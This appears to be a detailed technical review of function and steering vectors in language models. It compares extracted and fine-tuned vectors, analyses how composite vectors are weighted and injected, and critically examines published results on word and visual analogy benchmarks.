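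They also compared fine-tuned vectors with other ways of steering GPT-J on six simple relations. Activation addition, which needs no word pairs, runs the model on a single word such as "Plural" and injects the resulting activations, multiplied by five. Activation addition reached 18.0%, and subtracting the activations for "Singular" raised that only to 18.5%. The extracted function vector reached 42.3%, mean-centring 45.7% and the fine-tuned vector 75.2%. They injected the vectors at layer 15 but had trained the fine-tuned ones at layer 12, which probably explains most of the fine-tuned vectors' drop from 87.2% to 75.2%.

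Kang and colleagues describe the mean-centring result, 45.7%, as a gain of 3.4 points over the extracted function vector. However, Jorgensen and colleagues had already reported exactly 45.7% for a centred average of the whole residual stream, so the figure probably measures the performance of that different vector and not the effect of centring a function vector.

### Training without an extracted vector

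Kang and colleagues tested whether training makes the extracted vector unnecessary by starting from random numbers and training in the same way. The resulting vectors were less accurate on average than those that started from an extracted vector, and in the larger models they needed more training to come close. They conclude that the extracted vector is a key factor in the method's success. But training in the larger models lasted only five passes through the data, so the experiment shows that an extracted vector saves training, but not whether a random start would eventually catch up.

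Other results suggest that it can. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) train a vector directly to make the correct answer more likely. They tested it on seven tasks, including opposites, capitals and the sentiment of film reviews. When they injected it at the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it averaged 83.5%, compared with 37.3% for function vectors and slightly under 80% for eight examples in the prompt. They used more data than Kang and colleagues, with 240 training pairs and 160 validation pairs for opposites.

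In a different setting, starting from an extracted vector made the results worse. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a vector for each layer of a partly trained model, OLMo-2-7B, to make it answer in 42 writing systems. Vectors that started at zero worked for 38 to 41 of them, while vectors that started at the average change two examples cause in the activations worked for only 24 to 33. So an extracted vector may be a good starting point for a word relation with ten training pairs but a poor one in other settings.

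Training also settles how strongly to inject the vector. An extracted vector can point in a useful direction but be too short. For example, when Adler and colleagues doubled the injection strength, GPT-J got every past tense right. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes two ways to handle strength during training. Earlier methods keep it fixed, usually at 1, and search for the best value afterward. A newer method draws a random strength at each step from a set that matches the usual size of the activations at that layer, which gives better and less variable results.

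But strength alone does not explain the advantage of trained vectors. Gröger and colleagues compared trained and extracted vectors on nine behaviors in 18 models, including answering in French, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. They tried three kinds of extracted vector, at one layer or at all of them, and tuned the strength of each. The best extracted variant in each run scored 0.17 on average, against 0.68 for the trained vectors, out of a possible 1. The gap varied greatly by behavior. The two were nearly equal for answering in bullet points (0.88 and 0.89), but for copying the input the extracted vectors scored 0.07 and the trained ones 0.99.

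Trained vectors also work where extracted ones fail. Yang and colleagues trained a vector for the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last and still got 78.4%, while function vectors injected there reached 2.7%. Their vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers, where function vectors have almost none, so late layers can use an injected vector if it has the right content. This is compatible with the view that function vectors trigger a procedure in later layers, because a vector trained for a late layer appears to work differently. It immediately moves the activations toward the possible answer words, which is especially useful when a task has only two or three answers.

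*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) generates a new vector for each query. This may suit a task whose queries differ widely, but it produces no single vector that represents the relation and could be added to other vectors.

### Visual relations

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the method to two models that process images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each model is given a picture and the name of one object in it, and has to name the object in a certain relation to it, such as the one above it. They extracted a vector for each relation from prompts with four example pictures, then fine-tuned it on single pictures. Their loss doesn't penalize the vector's length, and they used much more data, with 1,000 artificial pictures for four spatial relations. They injected the vectors at layer 19 for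 artificial pictures and at layer 8 for photographs.

Fu and colleagues also tested the vectors on pictures of ten objects that did not occur in training, to check that the vectors had not simply learned which objects tend to be the answer. On these pictures, Qwen3-VL reached 72.2% with fine-tuned vectors, 23.3% with extracted ones and 21.3% with examples in the prompt. OpenFlamingo reached 13.6%, 11% and 9.4%, respectively.

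Each picture contains the named object and five others, so choosing one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time. In Qwen3-VL, the extracted vectors do barely better than that, and fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the success. In OpenFlamingo, even the fine-tuned vectors do worse than chance. They may help the model name some object in the picture, but there is little sign that they convey the relation. OpenFlamingo's vectors for the four relations are also nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90, while Qwen3-VL's differ clearly.

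Fu and colleagues also applied OpenFlamingo's vectors from the artificial pictures to photographs. These vectors worked about as well as vectors extracted from photographs, and sometimes better. This shows that the vectors don't depend on the style of the pictures, but it is not strong evidence about relations because the model is so weak.

### Human judgments and decoded words

Training for accuracy would be expected to raise accuracy, so Kang and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuned vectors bring the model's activations closer to human judgments of relations, which they did not use in training. The judgments come from two psychological experiments in which people arranged word pairs by how similar their relations were. For example, people consider "black:white" more like "happy:sad" than like "happy:joyful".

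For each word pair, the researchers gave the model the pair followed by an empty query, injected a vector at layer 12 and recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 13. They then measured how much these outputs differed between every two word pairs and correlated these differences with the human judgments. In GPT-J, the correlation for the second experiment was 0.61 without a vector, 0.67 with extracted vectors and 0.83 with fine-tuned ones. For the first experiment it was 0.42, 0.78 and 0.79, so extracted vectors alone gave nearly all of the improvement. Fine-tuned vectors gave the highest correlation in all four models and both experiments, but in Llama 2 they raised the correlation for the second experiment only from 0.73 without a vector to 0.75.

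Some of this agreement may come from the procedure. The word pairs are from SemEval, where all relations of one type share an extracted vector. If each pair received the vector for its own relation, pairs of the same type received identical extracted vectors, which would make their activations similar regardless of how the model processed the words. Kang and colleagues found that activations with extracted vectors are tightly grouped by type and that fine-tuned vectors loosen these groups. Having 79 different vectors instead of ten could produce much of that effect. The procedure may also partly explain why fine-tuned vectors for abstract relations cluster by type, since vectors of the same type had the same starting point.

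They also converted the vectors into words by combining each one with the attention output for a blank prompt, passing the result through layer 13 and the last layer, and reading off the most likely tokens. For singular to plural, the extracted vector gave "Bs", "balls", "VE", "rifles" and "frogs", while the fine-tuned one gave "Bs", "plural", "bags", "rifles" and "warehouses". For opposites, fine-tuning moved "opposite" from second place to first. For taking the first letter of a word and capitalizing it, both vectors gave words such as "acronym" and "initials". The paper shows these lists for only these three relations, and the changes are small.

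Trained vectors do not always decode to meaningful words. Yang and colleagues found that their late-layer vectors favored words related to the task, while their early-layer vectors gave irrelevant words. The early vectors produced relevant words only after the researchers applied a rotation estimated from how later layers transform the vector. As the title of *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) suggests, failing to decode is poor evidence that a vector will not steer.

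### What the vector no longer records

An entry of 0.3 in an extracted function vector means that the chosen heads together added an average of 0.3 to that dimension when the model processed examples of the relation. After fine-tuning, the entry has whatever value helped produce the right answers. The loss has no term keeping the vector near its starting point, and the length penalty pulls the vector toward zero.

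Gröger and colleagues compared trained vectors with extracted ones for the same behaviors. They extracted a vector at each layer by averaging the change that four examples in the prompt cause there. The trained and extracted vectors were almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.00 and 0.03 for most behaviors. Their effects became more similar in later layers, and near the end of the model, the changes that the examples and the trained vectors had caused in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

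The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the change caused by examples includes the contributions of all earlier layers, while each trained vector is only what the researchers add at one layer. Kang and colleagues also start with an extracted vector and update it relatively few times, so their vectors may keep more of the original. Even so, the result shows that a vector can produce a behavior without resembling the change that examples cause at the same layer.

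One reason is that many different vectors have nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random change to a steering vector falls in directions that do not affect the output, at least for small changes. Gröger and colleagues could turn their trained vectors by up to 34 degrees and keep at least 90% of the gain. The limit fell to 13 degrees when they turned one behavior's vector toward another's, such as from French toward pirate speech. Training therefore picks one of many workable vectors, and the individual entries of that vector have little meaning.

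A trained vector can also contain information that the model never had. One of the nine behaviors was replying with the word that an arbitrary table assigns to the first letter of the input. Trained vectors got this right 86% of the time, so they must have stored the table. Yang and colleagues found a milder case. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 46% on a second task with the same answers, "true" and "false", but at most 1.3% on five tasks with other answers, apparently because it had learned the answer words along with the task.

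There are limits to what training can add. Gröger and colleagues tried to train vectors for six rules in four models, such as giving one of three answers depending on the number of vowels in a list of made-up words. Training succeeded only where a simple linear classifier could already find the answer in the unmodified model's activations. For relations between words, testing on new pairs is a further check that the model supplies the answers, because a vector fine-tuned on a few dozen countries cannot have stored the capital of a country outside that set.

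## How are the vectors weighted, summed and inserted?

Kang and colleagues build each composite function vector from their 118 fine-tuned basis vectors and the source pair of the analogy the model has to solve.

### From a source pair to a composite vector

One of their examples is "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", where the expected answer is "signal". The procedure is:

1. Give the model the first source word, "nose", and inject the vector for one basis relation.
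2. Record the probability that the model gives to the second source word, "scent".
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for every basis relation, which yields 118 probabilities.
4. Convert the probabilities into one weight per relation.
5. Multiply each basis vector by its weight and add up the results.
6. Give the model the target word, "antenna", inject the sum, and read off the most likely next words.

Let $p_z = P(r \mid q, z)$ be the probability of the answer $r$ ("scent") after the query $q$ ("nose") when the vector for relation $z$ is injected. Step 4 turns each $p_z$ into a weight $w_z$, and the composite vector is $\mathbf{v}_C = \sum_z w_z \mathbf{v}_z$.

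A vector that leads the model from "nose" to "scent" probably represents something close to the relation between them. If the vector for an object and its typical action (such as "soldier" and "fight") makes "scent" likely and the vector for plurals does not, the object-action vector should get more weight. The psychological model BART needed separate training on each relation to produce such probabilities, whereas here the language model supplies them.

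These probabilities depend on more than how well the relation fits. A relation with one right answer, such as "capital", can give that answer a probability close to 1, while a looser relation divides the probability among many suitable words. A nose also sniffs and breathes, so even a well-chosen vector may give "scent" a low probability. Kang and colleagues write the pair as "nose: scent" in one place and "nose: smell" in another, and the two versions could produce quite different weights for the same relation. If "scent" is already fairly likely after "nose" without injection, a vector that has no effect is still weighted as if it had produced that probability. Subtracting the model's probability without injection would correct for this, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

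The target word does not affect the weights, so "furnace: coal" produces the same composite vector whether the target is "woodstove" or "stomach". If "stomach" requires a more abstract reading, that reading has to come from the layers after the injection.

Fu and colleagues follow the same steps with pictures and a pool of four relations: above, below, left of and right of. The source is a picture with two named objects, one of which may be above and to the left of the other. They also mention a mix of two vectors with both weights set to 0.5 by hand. They note that the method otherwise needs at least one example to determine which vectors to combine.

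Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a task vector as a weighted sum of attention heads and learn the weights by gradient descent. This requires training data for the task, whereas a composite function vector gets all its weights from a single pair.

### Two ways to turn probabilities into weights

Fu and colleagues divide each probability by the total:

$$w_z = \frac{p_z}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}}$$

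Kang and colleagues print a different rule. They first apply a softmax, a standard function for turning a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then a trained affine map, which multiplies the result by a matrix $A$ and adds a vector $b$:

$$w = A\,\sigma(p) + b, \qquad \sigma(p)_z = \frac{e^{p_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{p_{z'}}}$$

Unlike division, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities, the softmax by itself depends on the differences between them. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so no softmax output can be more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as large as another.

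Suppose the vectors for three relations give "scent" probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the other 115 vectors give "scent" a probability of zero.

| Basis relation | Probability of "scent" | Division | Softmax over 3 relations | Softmax over 118 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and typical action (soldier: fight) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
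| Location and item (bookshelf: books) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| Cause and effect (joke: laughter) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| Each of the other 115 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.008 |

With 118 relations, the 115 irrelevant ones together receive 97% of the softmax weight. Even if one vector gave "scent" a probability of 1 and all the others gave it 0, that relation's weight would be $e/(e+117)$, or about 2.3%, compared with 0.85% with equal weights. Before the affine map, the composite is therefore close to a plain average of all 118 vectors. Even in this extreme case, its cosine similarity to that average is about 0.99 if the vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

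All of this is arithmetic on the published formula, not a description of weights that Kang and colleagues measured. Their paper links to no code that would show what they computed, and there is some reason to think the formula is not quite what they used. They call the softmax output $P(z \mid q, r)$, the probability of the relation given the source pair. By Bayes' rule, if all relations are equally likely beforehand, that probability is $p_z$ divided by the total. A softmax gives this result if its inputs are log-probabilities, since $e^{\log p_z} = p_z$. Programs for language models often work with log-probabilities, so the experiments may have used the same rule as Fu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the text study.

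On far analogies, composites without the affine map already account for 14 of the 18.5 percentage points by which the full method improves GPT-J. Either the weights were more selective than the printed softmax allows, or a near-average of 118 vectors is itself helpful, perhaps because it steers the model toward a single related word. Injecting the plain average would be an easy way to test this, but Kang and colleagues do not report doing so.

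Division also has a weakness, because it discards the total. Probabilities of 0.006, 0.0015 and 0.0005 give the same weights as those in the table, although no vector makes "scent" at all likely. The softmax would give nearly equal weights, which is more reasonable when the evidence is this weak. A relation unlike any of the basis relations should produce low probabilities like these across the whole pool.

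### Why the composite may be too short

Like an extracted vector, a composite can be too short to have much effect, and averaging makes this more likely. Take $n$ basis vectors that are perpendicular to one another and all have length $L$. By Pythagoras' theorem, their sum has length $\sqrt{n}\,L$, so their average has length

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,L}{n} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The average of two such vectors has 71% of the original length, the average of four has 50%, and the average of 118 has only 9%. For unequal weights, the length is $L\sqrt{\sum_z w_z^2}$. In the "nose: scent" example, division gives a composite with 78% of the original length, while the softmax over 118 relations gives one with 9%. Doubling the strength of a single vector can greatly change how well it works, so shrinking the composite to less than a tenth of the original length is likely to matter.

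Nearly perpendicular vectors are a plausible assumption, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors are nearly perpendicular unless they have something in common. *Causality ≠ Invariance* finds that even two function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular if one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. But the vectors in a pool usually have something in common. For example, Kang and colleagues derived their 79 SemEval vectors from only ten extracted ones.

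Fu and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between their four spatial relation vectors range from -0.02 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL and from 0.90 to 0.96 in OpenFlamingo. If the four vectors in each model are equally long, their plain average has 63% of that length in Qwen3-VL and 98% in OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's vectors are so similar that any positive weights adding up to 1 produce almost the same composite, which leaves the source picture little influence on the result.

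It helps to separate what the vectors share from what distinguishes them. Write each basis vector as $\mathbf{v}_z = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{d}_z$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is the average of the whole pool and $\mathbf{d}_z$ is the remainder. If the weights add up to 1, then

$$\mathbf{v}_C = \mathbf{m} + \sum_z w_z \mathbf{d}_z$$

The vectors' shared part keeps its full length whatever the weights are, and only the parts specific to each relation shrink. Nearly equal weights would therefore preserve effects common to all the vectors, such as prompting a one-word answer, but lose most of the information about which relation is meant. Multiplying the composite by ten would not fix this, because the shared part would also become ten times too strong.

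### What the affine map can correct

The affine map can change both the proportions of the weights and their overall size, because its outputs do not have to be positive or add up to 1. Kang and colleagues introduced it mainly to deal with overlap in the pool. The basis relations come from four collections, so the pool contains, for example, three versions of the past tense and two of national currencies. They did not want to remove such near-duplicates by hand, so they used training to divide the weight among them. Each entry of $A$ sets how much the evidence for one relation adds to or subtracts from the weight of another.

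If $A$ is a full 118 by 118 matrix, it has 13,924 entries, and $b$ adds another 118. Kang and colleagues fitted these 14,042 parameters on 2,430 analogies, using the same loss as for the basis vectors. They describe sampling ten word pairs per relation and combining five source pairs with five target pairs into 25 analogies, which would give 2,950 analogies for 118 relations, not 2,430.

The training data also contain fewer distinct inputs than analogies. The input to the map depends only on the source pair, so the 25 analogies for one relation contain five different inputs. If all 2,430 analogies follow this design, the map was trained on about 490 different inputs, or one for every 29 parameters. Training lasted only five passes through the data for GPT-J, seven for the Llama models and ten for GPT-2, which limits overfitting but does not rule it out. On far analogies, adding the map made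 accuracy vary more between runs in three of the four models. In Llama 2, the reported spread rose from 2.0 to 11.5 percentage points.

A more basic concern is that training doesn't directly reward learning to blend vectors. Both pairs in every training analogy are examples of the same basis relation, so the best vector to inject may be the one that already exists for that relation. The composite is meant for relations outside the pool, but the map never has to produce a blend for one during training. It may still learn something useful for blending, such as which vectors reinforce each other.

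The vector $b$ also adds the same component, $\sum_z b_z \mathbf{v}_z$, to every composite. If the softmax is correct as printed, this component could easily dominate. The softmax output for a perfectly matching relation is only 1.4 percentage points higher than for one that does not match at all, so an entry of $A$ would have to reach about 35 for that difference to change a weight by 0.5. The optimizer, AdamW, usually changes an entry by at most about the learning rate in each step. For GPT-J the learning rate was 0.001, and five passes through 2,430 analogies allow at most 12,150 steps, enough to move an entry by about 12. This also suggests that the experiments used sharper weights than the formula implies. If they did not, much of what Kang and colleagues injected may have been the same vector every time. Building composites from mismatched source pairs would show how much the pair contributes.

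### What negative weights allow

Positive weights that add up to 1 place the composite between the basis vectors, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them. The affine map also permits negative weights, which subtract one vector from another. If two basis vectors have a large part in common, the combination $1.5\,\mathbf{v}_1 - 0.5\,\mathbf{v}_2$ keeps the common part at its original strength, strengthens what is specific to the first relation, and moves away from what is specific to the second. Todd and colleagues similarly use a fixed coefficient of -1 to remove "first item of the list" from a sum of three vectors.

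If the weights can have any size and sign, the composite can be any vector in the span of the basis vectors. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but 118 basis vectors span a subspace of at most 118 dimensions. No choice of weights can produce any part of a new relation's vector that lies outside that subspace.

Negative weights are also harder to interpret, because a weight of -0.5 can't be read as a degree of belief that "nose: scent" is an example of the relation, as a weight of 0.75 can. Subtracting the vector for a relation doesn't generally produce its converse either. Kang and colleagues' pool has separate vectors for "good: better" and "better: good", and for both directions of several other grammatical relations.

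### Layer and position

Kang and colleagues inject the composite at layer 12, the same layer where they trained the basis vectors. This is halfway through GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers and a little over a third of the way through the Llama models' 32. Training fits each vector to the layers after the injection point, so vectors trained at different layers could not simply be added together. They do not test whether another layer would work better for composites.

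Fu and colleagues inject vectors at the last token of the query. They tested vectors for single relations at every layer, and accuracy on the artificial pictures was highest around layer 19. They argue that representations in the early layers are not yet abstract enough, while an injection in the late layers comes too late to affect how the model relates the objects to each other.

A single injection is enough for these analogies because Kang and colleagues look only at the next token and count an answer as correct if it is among the five most likely. When Todd and colleagues had GPT-J generate several words, they added the vector at the last token of the prompt and again at every generated token. This can affect more of the text than intended. Given a sentence that asked for a synonym of "link", GPT-J with the English-to-French vector answered "lien" and then continued in French. A composite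 injected at every token could have the same side effect.

### Whether the source pair stays in the prompt

After computing the weights, Fu and colleagues remove the source picture. The model's input is then only the target picture and the name of one object in it, so any information from the source has to come through the composite.

The text study is ambiguous about whether the source pair is still in the prompt when Kang and colleagues inject the composite vector. In describing the method, they say that they inject it to solve "woodstove: ?", and their diagram likewise shows only "antenna: ?" as the prompt. But in describing the evaluation, they say that the models use the source pair as one-shot context, as in "furnace : coal :: woodstove : ?", and that this task compares the unmodified model with the composite. That would mean the source pair is still in the prompt during injection.

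If the pair is removed from the prompt, a correct answer shows that the composite can replace an example. Otherwise the model can also infer the relation from the prompt as usual, and the composite only has to improve on that. The composite may also need a different strength when the pair remains, because Kang and colleagues trained the basis vectors on prompts without examples, where the model's attention heads had no source pair to use.

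The results on BATS make it unlikely that they both removed the source pair from the prompt and used the softmax exactly as printed. BATS is a large collection of analogies that includes many inflections, such as "ability: abilities" and "following: follows". When the composites were built without the affine map, GPT-J's top five predictions included the expected word for 99.5% of these inflections. A near-average of 118 vectors carries almost no information about which inflection an analogy uses, so that information must have come from either a source pair left in the prompt or weights much more selective than the formula gives.

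## Do weighted combinations work on relations for which no vector was built?

In both word and picture tests, composite function vectors raised accuracy most on problems that were hard for the models. Whether they did so by representing a new relation is less certain, because many of the test relations resemble ones that already had a vector, and the published results include no run with deliberately wrong weights.

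### Near, far and SAT analogies

Kang and colleagues used two sets of problems that share no word pairs with their training data. The first is Green and colleagues' set of 40 near analogies, such as "furnace: coal :: woodstove: wood", and 40 far ones, such as "furnace: coal :: stomach: food". The second is 374 questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and from preparation materials. The original questions ask which of five word pairs is most like a given pair, such as "mason: stone". Kang and colleagues instead gave the model the first word of the correct pair, "carpenter", and had it produce "wood", so its scores can't be compared with students' scores.

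The table gives the percentage of problems for which the expected word was among the model's five most likely next words. When the model is used alone, its prompt includes the source pair as an example. The composites use fine-tuned basis vectors and the affine map, the trained step that adjusts the weights.

| Model | Near | Far | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0% | 22.5% | 19.8% |
| with composite | 58.5 ± 11.6% | 44.5 ± 8.7% | 28.6 ± 8.3% |
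| GPT-J alone | 75.0% | 42.5% | 33.4% |
| with composite | 78.0 ± 3.0% | 61.0 ± 5.4% | 49.1 ± 6.2% |
| Llama 2 alone | 77.5% | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| with composite | 74.5 ± 2.5% | 74.5 ± 11.5% | 56.3 ± 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 87.5% | 57.5% | 52.7% |
| with composite | 85.0 ± 2.0% | 74.0 ± 10.1% | 58.8 ± 9.3% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ in places from its running text. The text reports a GPT-J baseline of 49% on far analogies, rather than 42.5%. It also reports SAT gains of 12.9 percentage points for GPT-2 and 18.6 for GPT-J, but the tables imply gains of 8.8 and 15.7.

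Scores on far analogies rise by 14.5 to 22 points in all four models. The net gain equals 28 to 39% of the problems each model missed on its own. On the SAT questions, the net gain by the same measure is 24% for GPT-J but only 9 to 13% for the other three models. Kang and colleagues point out that they trained on simple words, so any gain on the SAT's harder vocabulary means the vectors are useful beyond the words used to make them.

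Near analogies hardly change in the larger models. The drops of 3.0 and 2.5 points in the Llama models are about one problem out of 40. The gap between near and far analogies therefore shrinks in every model, and in Llama 2 it disappears. Kang and colleagues suggest that a composite makes the models rely more on the relation and less on association, which would help with "stomach" and do little for "woodstove". The pattern is also some evidence against the simpler explanation that the composite only gets the model to answer with a single word. That should help with near analogies too, and Llama 2 misses enough of them to leave room for improvement.

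The paper describes its ± figures as standard errors in one place and as standard deviations over five runs in another. If they are standard deviations, Llama 3.1's five-run average on the SAT has an uncertainty of about 4 points, and its gain of 6.1 points is only one and a half times that. If they are standard errors, the uncertainty is larger than the gain. The same is true of Llama 2, so neither result is good evidence of an improvement on the SAT. GPT-J's gain of 15.7 points is well above the uncertainty in either case.

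The runs use different word pairs for training but the same test problems, so the ± figures leave out the uncertainty that comes from having only 40 far analogies. GPT-J solves 17 of them alone and an average of 24.4 with the composite. If the composite led it to solve seven new problems and lose none, a sign test, which treats each gain or loss as a fair coin toss, would give a 1.6% probability of a result at least this uneven. If it solved ten new ones and lost three, the probability would be 9%. The paper reports only totals, which are compatible with both cases. All four models improve, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they were tested on the same 40 problems, so a peculiarity of this small set could have helped them all.

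Scoring by the top five answers makes the test more lenient in one respect. A vector that moves "food" from eighth place to fifth after "stomach" turns a failure into a success, even though the model's first answer is still something else. The vector can do this by making "food" more likely or by pushing punctuation and other useless continuations out of the top five, and only the first has much to do with the relation. But some problems have several good answers, and requiring the expected word to come first would mark other reasonable answers wrong. Kang and colleagues complete "blindness: sight :: poverty" with "money" in their list of problems and with "wealth" elsewhere. Reporting first-answer accuracy as well, as they do for simple relations, would show how often the composite changes the model's actual answer.

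### Results on BATS

BATS is much larger, with 2,000 analogies covering 40 relations in four groups. The inflectional group covers grammatical forms ("ability: abilities"), and the derivational group covers words built from other words ("able: unable"). The other two groups concern meaning. Kang and colleagues illustrate the encyclopedic group with "cat: feline" and the lexicographic group with "bear: cub".

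| Model | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 83.4% | 59.0% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| composite without affine map | 90.2% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| composite with affine map | 83.6% | 59.8% | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-J alone | 95.3% | 80.0% | 65.2% | 51.3% |
| composite without affine map | 99.5% | 80.0% | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| composite with affine map | 98.2% | 80.4% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
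| Llama 2 alone | 98.0% | 91.8% | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| composite without affine map | 98.2% | 82.7% | 70.5% | 60.3% |
| composite with affine map | 98.6% | 88.6% | 75.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 99.4% | 95.7% | 87.4% | 67.0% |
| composite without affine map | 100.0% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| composite with affine map | 99.4% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 64.9% |

The full method improves GPT-2's accuracy on both kinds of meaning and changes GPT-J's little. It lowers the Llama models' accuracy in every group except inflections, where both models were already close to 100%. Most of these changes are smaller than the reported spread, which is 4 to 7 points for most entries. The largest drop, from 95.7% to 87.0% on derivational problems in Llama 3.1, is harder to attribute to that spread.

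Kang and colleagues again attribute the losses to interference with semantic association. This explanation fits the encyclopedic problems better than the derivational ones. Going from "able" to "unable" means adding a prefix, a formal rule that a model can infer from the source pair. Llama 3.1 evidently does so without added vectors, since it gets 95.7% right with one example.

The composite may also replace a precise relation with a vaguer one. The pool of basis relations includes plurals, comparatives and several verb forms, so a composite for an inflection can use a vector for that inflection. The pool also has a vector for turning adjectives into adverbs, but none for adding "un-", only broader ones for opposites. If so, a composite does the most harm when the model has already inferred the relation from the example and the pool can only approximate it. Composites may then be least useful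 for the relations they are meant to supply, unless the model fails on those relations by itself.

### Where the gain comes from

Kang and colleagues also built composites with parts of the method left out. They combined either the fine-tuned function vectors or the extracted ones without fine-tuning, each with and without the affine map. The table gives the change from the model alone, in percentage points.

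| Test and model | Extracted, no map | Extracted, with map | Fine-tuned, no map | Fine-tuned, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: GPT-2 | -2.0 | -2.5 | +3.4 | +8.5 |
| Near: GPT-J | -5.5 | -5.5 | -1.0 | +3.0 |
| Near: Llama 2 | -3.5 | -2.5 | -4.5 | -3.0 |
| Near: Llama 3.1 | -5.0 | -5.5 | -9.5 | -2.5 |
| Far: GPT-2 | +6.5 | +18.5 | +16.0 | +22.0 |
| Far: GPT-J | +7.5 | +8.0 | +14.0 | +18.5 |
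| Far: Llama 2 | +7.0 | +9.0 | +15.0 | +14.5 |
| Far: Llama 3.1 | +4.5 | -1.5 | +14.5 | +16.5 |
| SAT: GPT-2 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +8.8 |
| SAT: GPT-J | +1.4 | +3.3 | +11.0 | +15.7 |
| SAT: Llama 2 | -5.0 | +0.3 | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| SAT: Llama 3.1 | -3.8 | -2.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |

Combining extracted vectors without any training raises accuracy on far analogies by 4.5 to 7.5 points, which is only about two or three problems out of 40. The same combinations lower accuracy on near analogies in every model and on the SAT questions in both Llama models. So the activations that examples produce in a model are not, by themselves, a good general basis for building new relations this way.

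Fine-tuned vectors make the biggest difference. Even without the map, they raise accuracy on far analogies by 14 to 16 points in all four models, which is most or all of the full method's gain. The natural explanation is that fine-tuned vectors represent the basis relations better, so combinations of them work better too.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The fine-tuned pool is also far more varied, since its 79 SemEval vectors started from only ten. Fine-tuning may also have changed the vectors' lengths, and therefore the strength of the injection. All 118 vectors could also share information about what kind of answer to give, which would remain under almost any weighting. If most of the improvement came from this shared information, that could explain why four quite different models improved by nearly the same amount, although with so few problems the similarity may also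 be a coincidence.

The affine map adds less, and its effect is inconsistent. With fine-tuned composites, it improves 11 of the 12 results in the table above, usually by a few points. With extracted composites on far analogies, it adds 12 points in GPT-2 and subtracts 6 in Llama 3.1. On BATS it improves only six of 16 results and lowers all four for GPT-2. The BATS results are surprising because Kang and colleagues trained the map on analogies made from the basis relations, and BATS is the test most like those analogies. If the map had learned to divide the weight sensibly among overlapping relations, it should help most on BATS. It may instead have learned a general adjustment, such as a better overall strength, that suits some tests and not others.

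### How new are the relations?

Kang and colleagues say that Green's analogies and the SAT questions share no word pairs or relations with the training data. Overlap in word pairs is easy to check by comparing lists, but overlap in relations is much harder to check because Green's problems have no relation labels, and whether two pairs show the same relation depends on how narrowly relations are defined.

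On a read-through, the 40 far analogies seem to overlap a good deal with the pool. The table matches five of them with SemEval relations, which belong to the pool, though these matches are a matter of judgment.

| Far analogy | Relation in SemEval | SemEval example |
|---|---|---|
| aspirin: pain :: muffler: noise | Prevention | antidote: poison |
| flock: goose :: constellation: star | Collection and member | herd: cow |
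| burger: bun :: book: cover | Object and component | face: nose |
| pen: pig :: reservoir: water | Location and item | bookshelf: books |
| blindness: sight :: poverty: money | Object and what it lacks | war: tranquility |

One problem in Green's set, "blizzard: snowflake :: army: soldier", nearly repeats a pair from the SemEval collection. *Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity* (2012), which presents the collection, lists "army: soldiers" among the pairs for "a X is made from a collection of Y". People rated how well each pair expressed the relation, and "army: soldiers" came second with a score of 50.0, compared with 23.6 for "herd: cow" and -32.8 for "garden: plot". Fine-tuning used ten pairs per relation, sampled anew for each run, so some runs may have trained a vector to lead from "army" to "soldiers". This one problem is worth at most 2.5 points, but it shows that a check for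 identical pairs can miss near-duplicates.

Other far analogies have no obvious counterpart in the pool. The relation in "kitten: cat :: spark: fire" is something like an early, small form of a thing, and "revising: manuscript :: evolving: species" pairs a process of gradual change with what it changes. These are better tests of combination, but an average over all 40 problems doesn't show how the composites did on them.

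This matters because the same score could come from selecting an existing relation vector or from constructing a new relation by blending several. For "aspirin: pain :: muffler: noise", the source pair may simply select the existing vector for prevention, which then works in a new domain. That would still be useful, because crossing domains is what makes far analogies hard. For "kitten: cat :: spark: fire", no single vector seems right, so success would have to come from a blend.

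The gains are smaller on the SAT questions, which probably contain more relations that the pool lacks and more unusual words. Because the SAT questions differ from Green's in both vocabulary and how many answers fit, the comparison doesn't show whether composites work less well as relations become less familiar.

By contrast, Kang and colleagues state that the relations in BATS overlap significantly with those in the pool. BATS therefore tests whether composites preserve familiar relations, not whether they create new ones.

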